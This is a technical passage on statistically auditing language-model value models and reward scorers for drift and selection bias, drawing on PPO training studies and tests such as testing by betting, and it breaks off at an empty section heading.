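Position has the clearest published evidence, from a case in which drift ruined a training run. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses a value model to decide which tokens a language model should write more often. It gives each token an *advantage*, which measures how much better the response turned out than the value model expected. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the advantage is a weighted sum of the revisions that follow:

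$$A_t = R_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+2} + \lambda^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The constant $\lambda$, often 0.95, gives later revisions less weight. If the value model is efficient, the advantages average zero at every position.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve AIME problems with long chains of reasoning. Following common practice, they started the value model as a copy of a reward model. The reward model had been trained to score only the end-of-response token, and it gave lower scores to earlier tokens, where the text was less complete. The value estimates therefore tended to rise along a response, which biased the advantages upward, especially for earlier tokens. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The team attributed this collapse to the biased advantages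 because the reward came from a rule-based answer checker, which was unlikely to give short responses higher rewards.

A steady drift can produce this pattern. If the estimate rises by 0.01 per token for no good reason and $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places from the end receives a false advantage of 0.20, while a token five places from the end receives 0.045. Some implementations, including the one in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), then subtract the average advantage. This gives late tokens a negative bias, so training discourages them even when they are as good as the early ones.

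The drift can be large. Huang and colleagues list a reward model's scores for one short summary, which start at −4.87 and end at 0.65. One response can't establish drift, but they found that almost all scores before the end token were negative across all their policies and reward models.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and named the result VC-PPO. The first, *value pretraining*, addresses the positional drift. Before training the language model, they froze it, sampled responses from it, and trained the value model to predict the rewards those responses received. After this, the length collapse no longer occurred. The second, *decoupled GAE*, addresses a different problem. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has almost no influence on what the value model learns about tokens far from the end, since its weight 100 tokens earlier is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. The team therefore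 used $\lambda = 1$ to train the value model and kept 0.95 for the language model.

Their headline result is a rise in AIME accuracy from 5.6% to 49.0%, but these figures come from different settings. The lower one used a limit of 8,000 tokens and the higher one a limit of 16,000. With 8,000 tokens throughout, the results were:

| Training method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with value pretraining | 29.4% |
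| PPO with both changes | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no value model | 35.8% |

Value pretraining thus brought 23.8 of the 36.3 points gained, although PPO still did worse than GRPO until the team added the second change. Removing the drift may not explain all 23.8 points, because pretraining also trains the value model to predict which text tends to lead to a right answer. When the team varied the amount of pretraining, accuracy was 20.6% after 50 steps, 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150. The team suspected overfitting at 150 steps.

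*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a later system from the same group, gives further evidence. It combined seven changes to PPO and scored 60 on the 2024 AIME problems. Removing value pretraining brought back the collapse and lowered the score to 11, while removing decoupled GAE instead lowered it to 33.

These papers diagnosed the drift from plots of average values and advantages by position, without a formal test. An auditor can test for it formally by calculating the average revision between fixed token counts, keeping finished responses in the table, and clustering the standard errors by prompt.

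Fixing positional drift does not make a value model's revisions accurate. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues found that PPO value models' revisions moved in the same direction as rollout averages 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% late in training. In one response, after a false claim that an equation had only one solution, the rollouts' success rate fell by 0.99 while the value model's estimate rose by 0.04. Anyone who spotted the false claim could have predicted the terminal error. A second model's assessment of the latest step may therefore predict drift better than any surface feature of the text.

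### Training a model to predict the drift

Instead of guessing which features matter, the auditor can train a model to find them:

1. Split the prompts at random into a fitting set and a test set, and keep all the responses to a prompt together.
2. On the fitting set, train a model to predict the next revision or the terminal error from what is known at the checkpoint. This could be a linear regression on the listed features, a regularised regression on the scorer's hidden states, or a language model that reads the prefix. Use only the fitting set to choose its settings.
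3. Freeze the model and calculate its predicted drift, $\hat D_t$, for every row of the test set.
4. Test whether $\hat D_t R_{t+1}$ averages zero on the test set, with standard errors clustered by prompt. If the model predicts terminal errors, use those in place of the revisions.

$\hat D_t$ is already a fixed function of the prefix when the auditor opens the test set, so it is another $Z_t$. The auditor needs only one test, even if the model used thousands of features.

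The auditor should also report how large the drift is. The explained variance on the test set is

$$1 - \frac{\sum (R_{t+1} - \hat D_t)^2}{\sum R_{t+1}^2}.$$

The denominator uses the raw squared revisions because, for an efficient scorer, the best prediction of every revision is zero. The *effect size* is the average revision in the predicted direction, or the average of $R_{t+1}$ times the sign of $\hat D_t$. It is in the same units as the scorer's output. For the scorer that returns 0.5 until the answer appears, a model that has learned to recognise the two methods explains 36% of the variance in the terminal error at the first checkpoint, with an effect size of 0.3.

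Explained variance alone can make a serious drift look trivial. Suppose token-by-token revisions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a constant drift of 0.01. The drift explains about 1% of the variance in each revision, but over 100 tokens it adds up to 1.0, as large as the standard deviation of the total random movement. Explained variance can even be negative when the drift is real, if the model predicts its direction correctly but overestimates its size.

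If the model cannot predict revisions, the scorer may be efficient or the model may be too weak. To help distinguish these cases, the auditor can introduce a known fault, such as adding 0.05 to the estimate whenever the prefix ends in a list, and check whether the same procedure detects it.

### Testing many predictors without fooling oneself

With 20 predictors and 10 checkpoints, the auditor can run 200 tests. At the 5% level, a perfect scorer would fail about ten of them. The three main defences against these false alarms work well together.

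The auditor can *pre-register* the search by writing down the predictors, checkpoints and target before looking at any results. This matters because a few seemingly minor choices create many possible tests. Lee and Wang (2025), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, note that six predictors can form 63 different sets, even without squares or other transformations, and that the choice of set can strongly affect the result.

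The auditor can also correct the threshold. A Bonferroni correction for 200 tests requires a p-value below 0.00025. The audit then needs about 2.6 times as many prompts as a single test to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given drift. Holm's method has the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.

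Finally, the auditor can search freely on half of the prompts and test the findings on the other half. If three predictors look promising in the first half, the auditor needs to run only three tests on the second half, each at a level of 0.05/3.

A joint test of all the predictors avoids separate thresholds. For each prompt, the auditor adds up $Z_t R_{t+1}$ for each of the $d$ predictors to get a vector $g$. With $G$ prompts, $\bar g$ as the average vector and $\hat\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of $g$ across prompts, the statistic

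$$J = G\,\bar g^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\bar g$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom if the scorer is efficient. But useless predictors dilute it. If one predictor alone would give an 80% chance of detecting the drift, adding 19 unrelated ones lowers the chance to about 30%. Lee and Wang use a penalty to drop uninformative predictors, which made their tests more powerful in simulations.

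Economists also have to remove invalid predictors, because they can't be sure what information a forecaster had. A language-model auditor doesn't have this problem, since the scorer receives the whole prefix and any predictor computed from it is valid.

### Testing by betting

A deployed scorer needs repeated checks, but an ordinary test at the 5% level assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor tests after every batch and stops at the first significant result, false alarms become much more common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a famous study of "power posing". Its lead author later disowned the conclusion, partly because the team had checked for an effect after each small group of subjects.

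*Testing by betting* remains valid no matter how often the auditor looks. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the scorer is wrong. Before each result, the auditor chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in PPO), using only earlier data. Wealth then changes according to

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(1 + \lambda_t\,x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is a revision or a terminal error. A positive stake bets that the estimate is too low, and a negative one that it is too high. If the scorer is efficient, $x_t$ averages zero given everything the auditor knew when choosing the stake. The bet is therefore fair, and wealth is a martingale.

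When the estimates are probabilities, $x_t$ lies between −1 and 1, so a stake between −0.5 and 0.5 can lose at most half the current wealth. Ramdas and colleagues advise against ever risking all of it, because wealth that reaches zero can't grow again, however strong the later evidence. Unbounded reward scores don't fit this scheme directly, since no fixed nonzero stake is safe.

The auditor can use *Ville's inequality* to decide when wealth is high enough to reject efficiency. If a martingale starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the probability that it *ever* reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. This is because fair bets can't raise the average wealth above 1. If the auditor stopped betting on reaching 20, and more than one run in twenty got there, those runs alone would push the average above 1. An auditor who rejects efficiency when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false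 alarm over the whole life of the monitor.

In the following invented run, the auditor suspects that the scorer is too optimistic and always stakes −0.5:

| Prompt | Estimate | Final judgment | Terminal error | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.85 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.45 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.30 | 2.24 |
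| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | 0.90 | 2.02 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 1.35 | 2.73 |

A wealth of 2.73 is only weak evidence, but at this rate it would pass 20 at about the 18th prompt. A milder fault takes longer to detect. If the scorer always returned 0.7 and half the responses succeeded, wealth would typically reach 20 after about 44 prompts with the same stake, and after about 34 with the best possible stake, −0.95. If 70% of the responses succeeded, matching the scorer's estimate, wealth would typically shrink by about 2% per prompt.

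*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022) uses bets of this kind to estimate averages. The method requires only that the results are bounded and have the stated average given the past, not that they are independent, equally variable or normally distributed, so rare failures can't cause excessive false alarms. In the earlier case of one fatal error per thousand responses, a bettor who staked +0.5 against a correct estimate of 0.999 would have a wealth of only 1.28 after 500 successes in a row.

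The auditor can also bet using a learned predictor of drift, with the direction and size of the stake depending on $\hat D_t$. The auditor can retrain the predictor after every prompt, because each prompt is used for testing before it is used for training. To test 20 predictors, the auditor can give each an account with a starting wealth of 0.05 and reject efficiency when the total reaches 20. Ramdas and colleagues note that combining accounts this way is valid even when they depend on each other. If only one predictor works, its account must grow 400-fold, which takes about twice as long as growing 20-fold.

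### The order of prompts and the bets within each one

The auditor must fix the order of the prompts without using their results. A one-off audit should use a random order, and in deployment the auditor can use the order in which prompts arrive. The auditor must then update wealth in that order, even if a later prompt's response finishes first. Otherwise short responses enter the record early, and if they succeed more often than long ones, a perfect scorer will at first look too pessimistic.

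The simplest way to handle dependence within a prompt is to make one bet per prompt. The auditor fixes the stake before seeing any of the prompt's responses, averages $x_t$ over all the responses and checkpoints, and updates wealth once. If a scorer misjudges a problem in the same way across 4 responses with 10 checkpoints each, this counts as one error rather than 40.

An auditor testing strong efficiency can also bet on each revision in a response in turn and multiply the results, because under strong efficiency each revision averages zero given everything before it. Multiplying bets on terminal errors is not valid, because errors from different checkpoints share the same final judgment. Suppose a scorer correctly returns 0.7 at two checkpoints, and the auditor stakes −0.5 on each terminal error and multiplies the results. The two bets always win or lose together, so expected wealth grows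 by about 5% per response. Starting from 1, it would exceed 20 after 60 responses even though the scorer's estimates are correct.

A monitor that has run for a long time may respond slowly to a new fault. In the example where 70% of responses succeed, 200 prompts typically reduce the auditor's wealth to about 0.009. If the success rate then fell to 50%, the auditor would need about 113 more prompts to reach 20, instead of the 44 needed from a starting wealth of 1. The auditor can open a new account with a wealth of 1 every month, but then each month has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. To limit the chance to 5% for the whole year, the auditor can start each of the 12 monthly accounts with 1/12 and reject efficiency when their total reaches 20.

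## Checking the scorer on the choices that steering makes

The tests so far check a scorer on text that the policy wrote without steering. A steering system uses the scorer's estimates to compare continuations of the same prefix and keeps those with high scores. A scorer can pass these tests and still be useless for that comparison. Its estimates can also be right on average but too high for the continuations that the system keeps.

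### Scorers that pass but cannot steer

A scorer that returns the average reward for every prefix has no average drift, and it gives all candidates the same score. To expose it, the auditor can calculate how much of the variance in final judgments the estimates account for at each checkpoint:

$$I_t = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

In the two-method problem, the results are:

| Scorer | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
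|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Ideal, but one checkpoint late | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always returns the average | 0 | 0 |

The ratio is meaningful only for an efficient scorer, because noise raises it. A scorer that returns the truth plus or minus 0.15 at random has a ratio of 0.45 at the first checkpoint, higher than the ideal. The auditor should also report the squared correlation between the estimates and the final judgment, which matches the ratio for an efficient scorer but is only 0.29 for the noisy one.

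The late scorer is harder to detect than the constant one. It reports each correct estimate one checkpoint late, so its estimates still form a martingale relative to their own past and pass every test of weak efficiency. But it gives every continuation of a prefix the same estimate, because the estimate doesn't yet reflect the new text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that steering token by token with such a scorer just reproduces the base model. The paper also describes a task in which ordinary training produces a similar delay. Success depends on whether the sum of several bits is even, and the next bit reveals the answer. The trained scorers learned the values of prefixes that included the revealing bit much sooner than those of prefixes that ended just before it, where the choice had to be made.

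Differences between prompts can also make a scorer look more useful than it is. Suppose a model solves half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A scorer that returns each prompt's success rate at every checkpoint has a ratio of 0.64, yet it can't help choose between two continuations of the same prompt. The auditor should therefore also sample several continuations of each prefix, calculate the variance of the scorer's estimates across them, and divide the average variance by the average uncertainty remaining at the prefix. For the ideal scorer in the two-method problem, the result is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 for the first step and 0.04/0.16 = 0.25 for the second. For the scorer that returns only the prompt's success rate, it is zero.

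### Ranking continuations of the same prefix

Estimates can vary among continuations for bad reasons, so the auditor also has to check whether better continuations get higher estimates. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this for a PPO value model. They sampled five possible next steps from a shared prefix, ran 256 rollouts from each, and checked whether the value model gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest rollout average. Random guessing would pick that step about 20% of the time. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the value model stayed near chance for most of training and improved only slightly. Their own method replaced the value model with rollout averages, which identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training.

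The same team's value models seemed well trained, since their estimates explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. That figure pools all prompts, so a model can score well by separating easy problems from hard ones. The team also found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so continuations of the same prefix give the value model little variance to learn from.

Small differences between steps also make the ranking test unreliable. At a success probability of 0.5, the difference between two averages of 256 rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.044. If all five steps are equally good, which one looks best in the rollouts is random, and even a perfect scorer would pick that step only 20% of the time.

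A better measure is the *gain from choosing*, which is the rollout average of the scorer's preferred step minus the rollout average across all the candidates. Equally good steps add nothing to it, and rollout noise doesn't bias it because the scorer's preference doesn't depend on the rollouts. With two random first steps in the two-method problem, the gain is 0.15 for the ideal scorer and zero for a constant scorer.

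The auditor may also want to know the largest gain that any scorer could achieve. Picking the step with the highest rollout average and reporting that average tends to overstate the step's value, because the highest average is partly luck. If two steps each have a success probability of 0.5 and eight rollouts, the higher average is expected to exceed 0.5 by about 0.10. The auditor can avoid this bias by using half of each step's rollouts to pick a step and the other half to estimate its value, though the pick may not be the best step.

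### Whether estimates move in the right direction

Wang and colleagues compared successive points in one response rather than alternative continuations. PPO's agreement with rollouts, which fell from 50.34% to 45.91% as mentioned earlier, was measured over five stages of training. At each stage, they took eight responses to each of 64 prompts and ran 128 rollouts from nine positions in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length. They then checked whether PPO's estimates and the rollout results changed in the same direction between neighbouring positions.

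Their alternative, TPPO, uses the value model that accumulates log-odds token by token. To isolate the effect of this design, they froze one policy and trained three value models on it:

| Value model | Agreement, all nonzero changes | Agreement, changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared-error loss | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy loss | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| Cumulative log-odds, cross-entropy loss | 52.71% | 53.94% |

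In the first column, the 95% interval for the cumulative model runs from 51.67% to 53.77%, so it does slightly better than chance. The intervals for both standard models include 50%.

Rollout noise makes any scorer look closer to chance. If the scorer gets the direction right with probability $a$, the rollouts get it right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

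$$\tfrac12 + 2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $q = 0.8$, a scorer that is right 60% of the time shows 56% agreement. Noise can't push the agreement of a better-than-chance scorer below 50%, so it doesn't explain the 45.91%. Drift with position might explain it. Suppose a value model's estimates fall on 80% of intervals regardless of the text, while the true success probability rises on 60% of them. Agreement would then be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44%. Comparing continuations of equal length from the same prefix removes this effect, which is a reason to prefer the ranking test when auditing a scorer for steering.

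The filter in the last column of the table is weak, because noise alone would let an interval with no true change pass about 32% of the time. An alternative is to regress the change in the rollout average on the change in the estimate. As in the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, rollout noise doesn't bias the slope, which is 1 for an ideal scorer. The regression also gives large changes more weight than trivial ones.

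Replacing the value model raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.5% to 45.9%, a large gain given that the new value model is barely better than chance at predicting direction. The gain may be partly because the main experiments set PPO's $\lambda$ to 1, which makes each token's advantage the final reward minus the current estimate. The level of the estimate then matters as well as its direction, and the cumulative model's levels were closer to the rollout averages on test problems.

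Another of the paper's results shows how sign agreement can mislead. In the last four stages, the sign of TPPO's advantages agreed with a rollout-based reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than standard PPO's did. But when the reward is 0 or 1, the reward alone determines the advantage's sign for any estimate strictly between 0 and 1. The signs can still disagree where all 128 rollouts end the same way as the original response, because the reference advantage is then exactly zero. The standard policy seems to have reached such prefixes more often. Its share of intervals with any measured change was 14 to 20 points lower than TPPO's. This gap was within two points of the gap in sign agreement at every stage, so most of the apparent improvement in sign agreement probably comes from the policies rather than the value models.

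### Two changes in the score when a system selects

Selection raises the score of a perfect scorer, and it should. In the two-method problem, suppose a system samples two first steps independently and keeps the better one. It ends up with the worse method only if both samples use it, which has probability 1/4. The average estimate after selection is therefore

$$\tfrac34 \times 0.8 + \tfrac14 \times 0.2 = 0.65,$$

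up from 0.5 at the start. If the base model then finishes the response alone, 65% of the responses succeed and the estimates have no further drift. (A soft value already drifts upward under its own tilted policy, so an auditor should measure the rise in the success probability.)

A noisy scorer's estimates rise for a second reason. Suppose two continuations have the same true value $m$, and the scorer returns $m + e_1$ and $m + e_2$, where the errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, so the winning score exceeds $m$ by

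$$E[\max(e_1,e_2)] = \tfrac12 E|e_1 - e_2|.$$

The difference $e_1 - e_2$ is normal with standard deviation $s\sqrt2$, and the average absolute value of such a variable is $s\sqrt2 \times \sqrt{2/\pi}$. Half of that is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi} \approx 0.56\,s.$$

With $s = 0.1$, the winning score is 0.056 too high on average, although each score was unbiased before the selection. If the scorer's next reading has new, independent noise, the estimate falls by 0.056 on average. Mudgal and colleagues used six blocks in one experiment. With six equal candidates, the same noise would make the winning score 0.13 too high on average.

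When the candidates differ by $\delta$, the overstatement becomes

$$s\sqrt2\;\phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With $\delta = s = 0.1$, it is 0.044, and the system picks the worse candidate 24% of the time. The overstatement is largest for equal candidates, where a wrong choice costs nothing. It still matters if the system compares the winning score with a threshold or with the scores of other prefixes.

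Perfect calibration on ordinary samples doesn't prevent this. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with a success probability of 0.8, and half are hard, with a success probability of 0.2, whatever the model writes in its first step. A scorer uses each first step to classify the prompt as easy or hard and is right 75% of the time, with independent errors across steps. It returns 0.65 for "easy" and 0.35 for "hard", which are the success rates on ordinary samples. If a system samples two first steps and keeps the higher-scoring one, the winner scores 0.65 on 15/16 of easy prompts and 7/16 of hard ones, so only 61% of the winners with that score succeed. The Mincer-Zarnowitz slope on ordinary samples is still 1, because that regression never uses the score of the losing candidate.

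### Testing the winning score

To separate the real gain from the false one, the auditor can select once and then stop steering:

1. Sample $K$ continuations of a prefix from the base policy and score them all.
2. Keep the one with the highest score, and record that score.
3. Finish it one or more times with the policy that the scorer assumes, without further selection.
4. Subtract the average final judgment from the winning score.
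5. Repeat for several values of $K$, including 1, and cluster the standard errors by prompt.

The result for $K = 1$ is the scorer's ordinary bias, and any increase beyond it comes from selection. For the two-method problem, with normal noise of 0.1, the test would find:

| Candidates | True value of the winner | Winning score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
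| 4 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Going from four candidates to eight raises the winning score by about 0.08 but the true value by less than 0.04. A developer who saw only the scores would overestimate the benefit of the extra candidates. Hariri and colleagues warn of the same danger when choosing among finished responses, where taking the highest of more scores increases exposure to the scorer's errors. One completion per winner is enough to estimate an average. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.01, so the test could detect an overstatement of 0.03.

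Step 3 must switch steering off, because later steered choices would raise the success rate and hide the scorer's overstatement. If the system in the two-method problem also keeps the better of two second steps, the average success probability rises from 0.65 to 0.75. An inflated score of 0.68 would then look too low instead of too high.

For token-by-token control, the auditor varies the steering strength $\lambda$ instead of $K$. With many equally good tokens and independent normal noise, the score of the token chosen by the exponential rule is too high by about $\lambda s^2$. At $\lambda = 2$ and $s = 0.1$, the excess is only 0.02, because this rule still often picks tokens with lower scores.

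Checking with a second scorer takes less compute than checking with rollouts. The auditor selects a continuation with one scorer, scores it again with the other, and compares the difference between the two scores with the difference on unselected continuations. This catches only errors that the two scorers don't share. If both score confident wording too high, for example, both will give too high a score to a continuation selected for its confident wording.

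Unlike random noise, such an error persists because the wording stays in the text. The score doesn't fall at the next checkpoint, and it may never fall if the final judgment is the scorer's own output. These errors can also add up. Suppose each new block of text adds a lasting error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a system chooses between two equally good blocks ten times. On an unbounded reward scale, the final score will be about 0.56 too high. The auditor should therefore use an independent label and repeat the test after several rounds of selection.

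### Errors that build up over a long response

The effect of errors in the estimates on the text can grow even when the errors stay small. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a response succeeds if it contains no c. Ideal steering would remove every c and write a and b equally often. Suppose the scorer is exact except that its estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. If the system multiplies each letter's probability by the estimate, as in FUDGE, it writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524.

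The mistake is trivial for one letter, but it accumulates. The total variation distance between the steered responses and the ideal ones, where 1 would mean no overlap, is about 0.19 after 100 letters, 0.37 after 400 and 0.98 after 10,000. All the responses still succeed, so measuring the success rate would not reveal the mistake. But the mix of responses is wrong, which matters if steering is supposed to preserve the base model's other qualities.

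The no-drift property determines whether such errors accumulate. Under this steering rule, each piece of text gets its base probability times its estimate, divided by the average estimate over all possible next pieces. Multiplying these probabilities over a response $y$ with $T$ pieces gives

$$P_{\text{steered}}(y) = P_{\text{base}}(y)\;\frac{S_T}{S_0}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{S_t}{E_{\text{base}}[S_{t+1}\mid H_t]}.$$

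If the estimates have no drift, every factor in the product is 1, and only the final score affects which responses the system favours. In the letter example, the factor is 1.1/1.05 after an a and 1/1.05 after a b, so a response gains extra probability with almost every a it contains. An auditor could detect this fault on ordinary samples, because when the latest letter is an a, the next estimate is about 4.5% lower on average.

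Rohatgi and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If every estimate is within a factor $\kappa$ of the truth, they can in general bound the distance between the steered and ideal responses only by $T\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. If the estimates also have no drift, the bound is $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$ at any length. With errors of at most 1%, the second bound is 0.14, while the first already exceeds 1 at eight tokens and so guarantees nothing. The estimates must be accurate as well as free of drift, because a constant scorer also makes every factor 1 but leaves the base model unchanged. Scores built from the ratio of two language models' probabilities have no drift by construction. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this could explain reports that such scores steer individual tokens better than separately trained value models.

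Their own method, VGB, tolerates drift by allowing each step to either add a token or remove the latest one. The relative weight of removal is the current prefix's estimate, and the weight of adding a token is its base probability times the longer prefix's estimate. If the final rewards are exact and the intermediate estimates are within a constant factor of the truth, the finished responses follow the ideal distribution as closely as desired, but the bound on the number of steps needed grows roughly with the cube of the response length.

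In an experiment on writing Python test cases, VGB matched the ideal distribution of test-case lengths more closely than token-by-token steering, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 (standard errors 8.0 and 6.6). The two methods performed about equally on the types of data in the test cases and on the share of distinct outputs.

### Predicted gain as a search signal

Some search methods are designed to look for drift. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Doob decomposition, a theorem that splits any series with finite averages into a martingale and a predictable part. The method simulates a short continuation of each candidate step and measures the language model's confidence in it. It favours the steps with the largest expected rise in confidence, drops paths that fall far behind the best one, and stops searching when the largest expected rise is almost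 zero.

This doesn't contradict the efficiency hypothesis, because the model's confidence in its own text is not a forecast of the final judgment and need not be a martingale. If the method used exact success probabilities instead, each candidate's gain would be its revision, and the average gain over all continuations of a prefix would be zero. Ranking continuations of one prefix by gain would then be the same as ranking them by estimate, but ranking continuations of different prefixes this way can be a mistake. A path that rose from 0.3 to 0.5 has gained more than one that rose from 0.90 to 0.92, but it is much less likely to succeed.

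The evidence that correct reasoning has upward drift is weak. On a set of logical reading questions, Li and colleagues found an average predicted gain of −0.458 on correct paths and −1.027 on incorrect ones, so confidence fell on average even when the answer was right. The comparison also sorts paths by outcome, which would produce a gap between the two averages even for a perfect forecaster.

The pruning rule has a similar problem. If the estimate were efficient, Ville's inequality would guarantee that a path at 0.1 has at most a one-in-eight chance of ever reaching 0.8 if the base policy continues it. Li and colleagues instead cite an inequality for series that tend to rise, and apply it to the gap between a path and the current leader. That inequality limits how likely the gap is to become large, but it doesn't show whether a large gap will close.

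The method still works reasonably well in practice. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 60.2% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 59.5% for the best earlier method of the same kind, and used 32% less computation. Ordinary step-by-step generation scored 44.9% with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Replacing only the earlier method's scoring rule with predicted gain raised accuracy on MATH500 from 37.2% to 38.2%, or five more problems out of 500. The saving in computation is therefore better established than the gain in accuracy.

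Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores and pruning decisions may get worse if the language model is poorly calibrated. An auditor can measure that risk with the ranking test, using the model's confidence as the score and checking whether the continuations with the highest scores succeed most often.

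## Tracing a failed test to its cause and repairing the scorer

A failed test rarely shows why the estimates drift. The same pattern can come from the scorer's training, the policy that wrote the text, or the way the auditor prepared the data. Mistakes in the audit take very little work to fix, so the auditor should rule them out before retraining anything.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Confirming check |
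|---|---|---|
| Same average terminal error at every estimate | Training labels from a stronger or weaker policy; a pairwise reward's arbitrary zero | Repeat the test on text from the training policy, and against the scorer's own final score |
| Slope above 1 | Compressed estimates; slow updating; a training penalty on jumps | Regress the terminal error on the last two estimates: coefficients near 1 and −1 suggest slow updating, and 1 and 0 suggest compression |
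| Slope below 1 | Noise; over-reaction; overfitting; an audit that dropped prompts with all-right or all-wrong responses | Restore the dropped prompts, then take a second reading with independent noise |
| Positively correlated revisions | Slow updating; lasting bias on some topics; a test run on log-odds | Convert to probabilities, then add the topic and starting estimate as predictors |
| Negatively correlated revisions | Noise; overshooting; an audit that subtracted each response's average revision | Use raw revisions, then average several readings |
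| Excess movement | Noise; over-reaction; forgetting earlier text | Compare with rollouts: an over-reacting scorer is too certain, a forgetful one too uncertain |
| Drift with position | No training on prefixes; discounting or token penalties; an audit that dropped finished responses | Use fixed token counts, keep finished responses, and correct for discounts and penalties |
| Jump at the last token | Training on the last token only; real information in the decision to stop | Return to prefixes near the end and sample the next token several times |
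| Drift only on the deployed system's text | A change of policy; steering left on | Turn steering off, then compare text from the training and deployed policies |

### Scores that training never determined

Drift with position and a jump at the last token often both come from training the reward model only on finished responses. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this training can leave a prefix's score at any value, because the loss doesn't depend on the scores of unfinished prefixes. In the paper's extreme example, the score stays at zero until the last token, where the whole reward appears. Steering with that model would not change the base model's choice of any earlier token.

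The theorem describes which prefix scores the loss permits. A real network uses the same weights for prefixes and finished responses, so its prefix scores need not be random, but training does not correct them when they are wrong. Standard reward models have near-chance accuracy on half-finished responses, which fits this explanation.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train on prefixes as well. They cut both responses to the first $i$ tokens, let the cut versions inherit the label of the full ones, and minimise

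$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y^{\text{chosen}}_{1:i}) - r(y^{\text{rejected}}_{1:i})\big)$$

for every length $i$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, they argue, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that a response starting with one prefix beats a response starting with the other.

However, no single score per prefix can satisfy that condition for every pair. Suppose prefix A always ends with a reward of 0, prefix C always ends with 1, and prefix B ends with +20 or −20 with equal chance. B wins half its comparisons with A and half with C, so all three scores would have to be equal. But C beats A 73% of the time, so C's score would have to be higher than A's. Training can only produce a compromise, and its scores need not be conditional means on any scale.

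A later paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), shows that inherited labels can also rank prefixes wrongly. In its counterexample, the best response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats each of two bad ones. The best response and the two bad ones share a prefix, which therefore wins one comparison in three against the mediocre response's prefix. The trained model scores the shared prefix lower by $\log 2$, or 0.69, even though only that prefix can lead to the best response.

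Whether this is an error depends on what the scorer should forecast. Rashid and colleagues judge a prefix by its best possible completion, so they also fault scorers that forecast the expected reward. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance and another always leads to 4. A scorer that forecasts the mean correctly returns 0 and 4, even though the first prefix has the higher best possible reward. For an efficiency audit, the problem with inherited labels is that they depend on how often each ending appears in the dataset, which may have little to do with how often the continuation policy would generate it.

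The new scorer learns to estimate the reward of the best possible completion by moving each estimate toward the highest estimate among the possible next tokens. Even a perfect scorer of this kind would fail a drift test on ordinary samples, because the policy often doesn't choose the best token and the estimate then falls. Such a scorer may still be useful for steering. On 100 summarisation prompts, the new scorer reached an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the model trained on inherited labels and 1.15 for a scorer of expected reward, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.19. The new scorer also had a different architecture, so the training target may not explain the whole difference.

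### Labels from other policies and noisy labels

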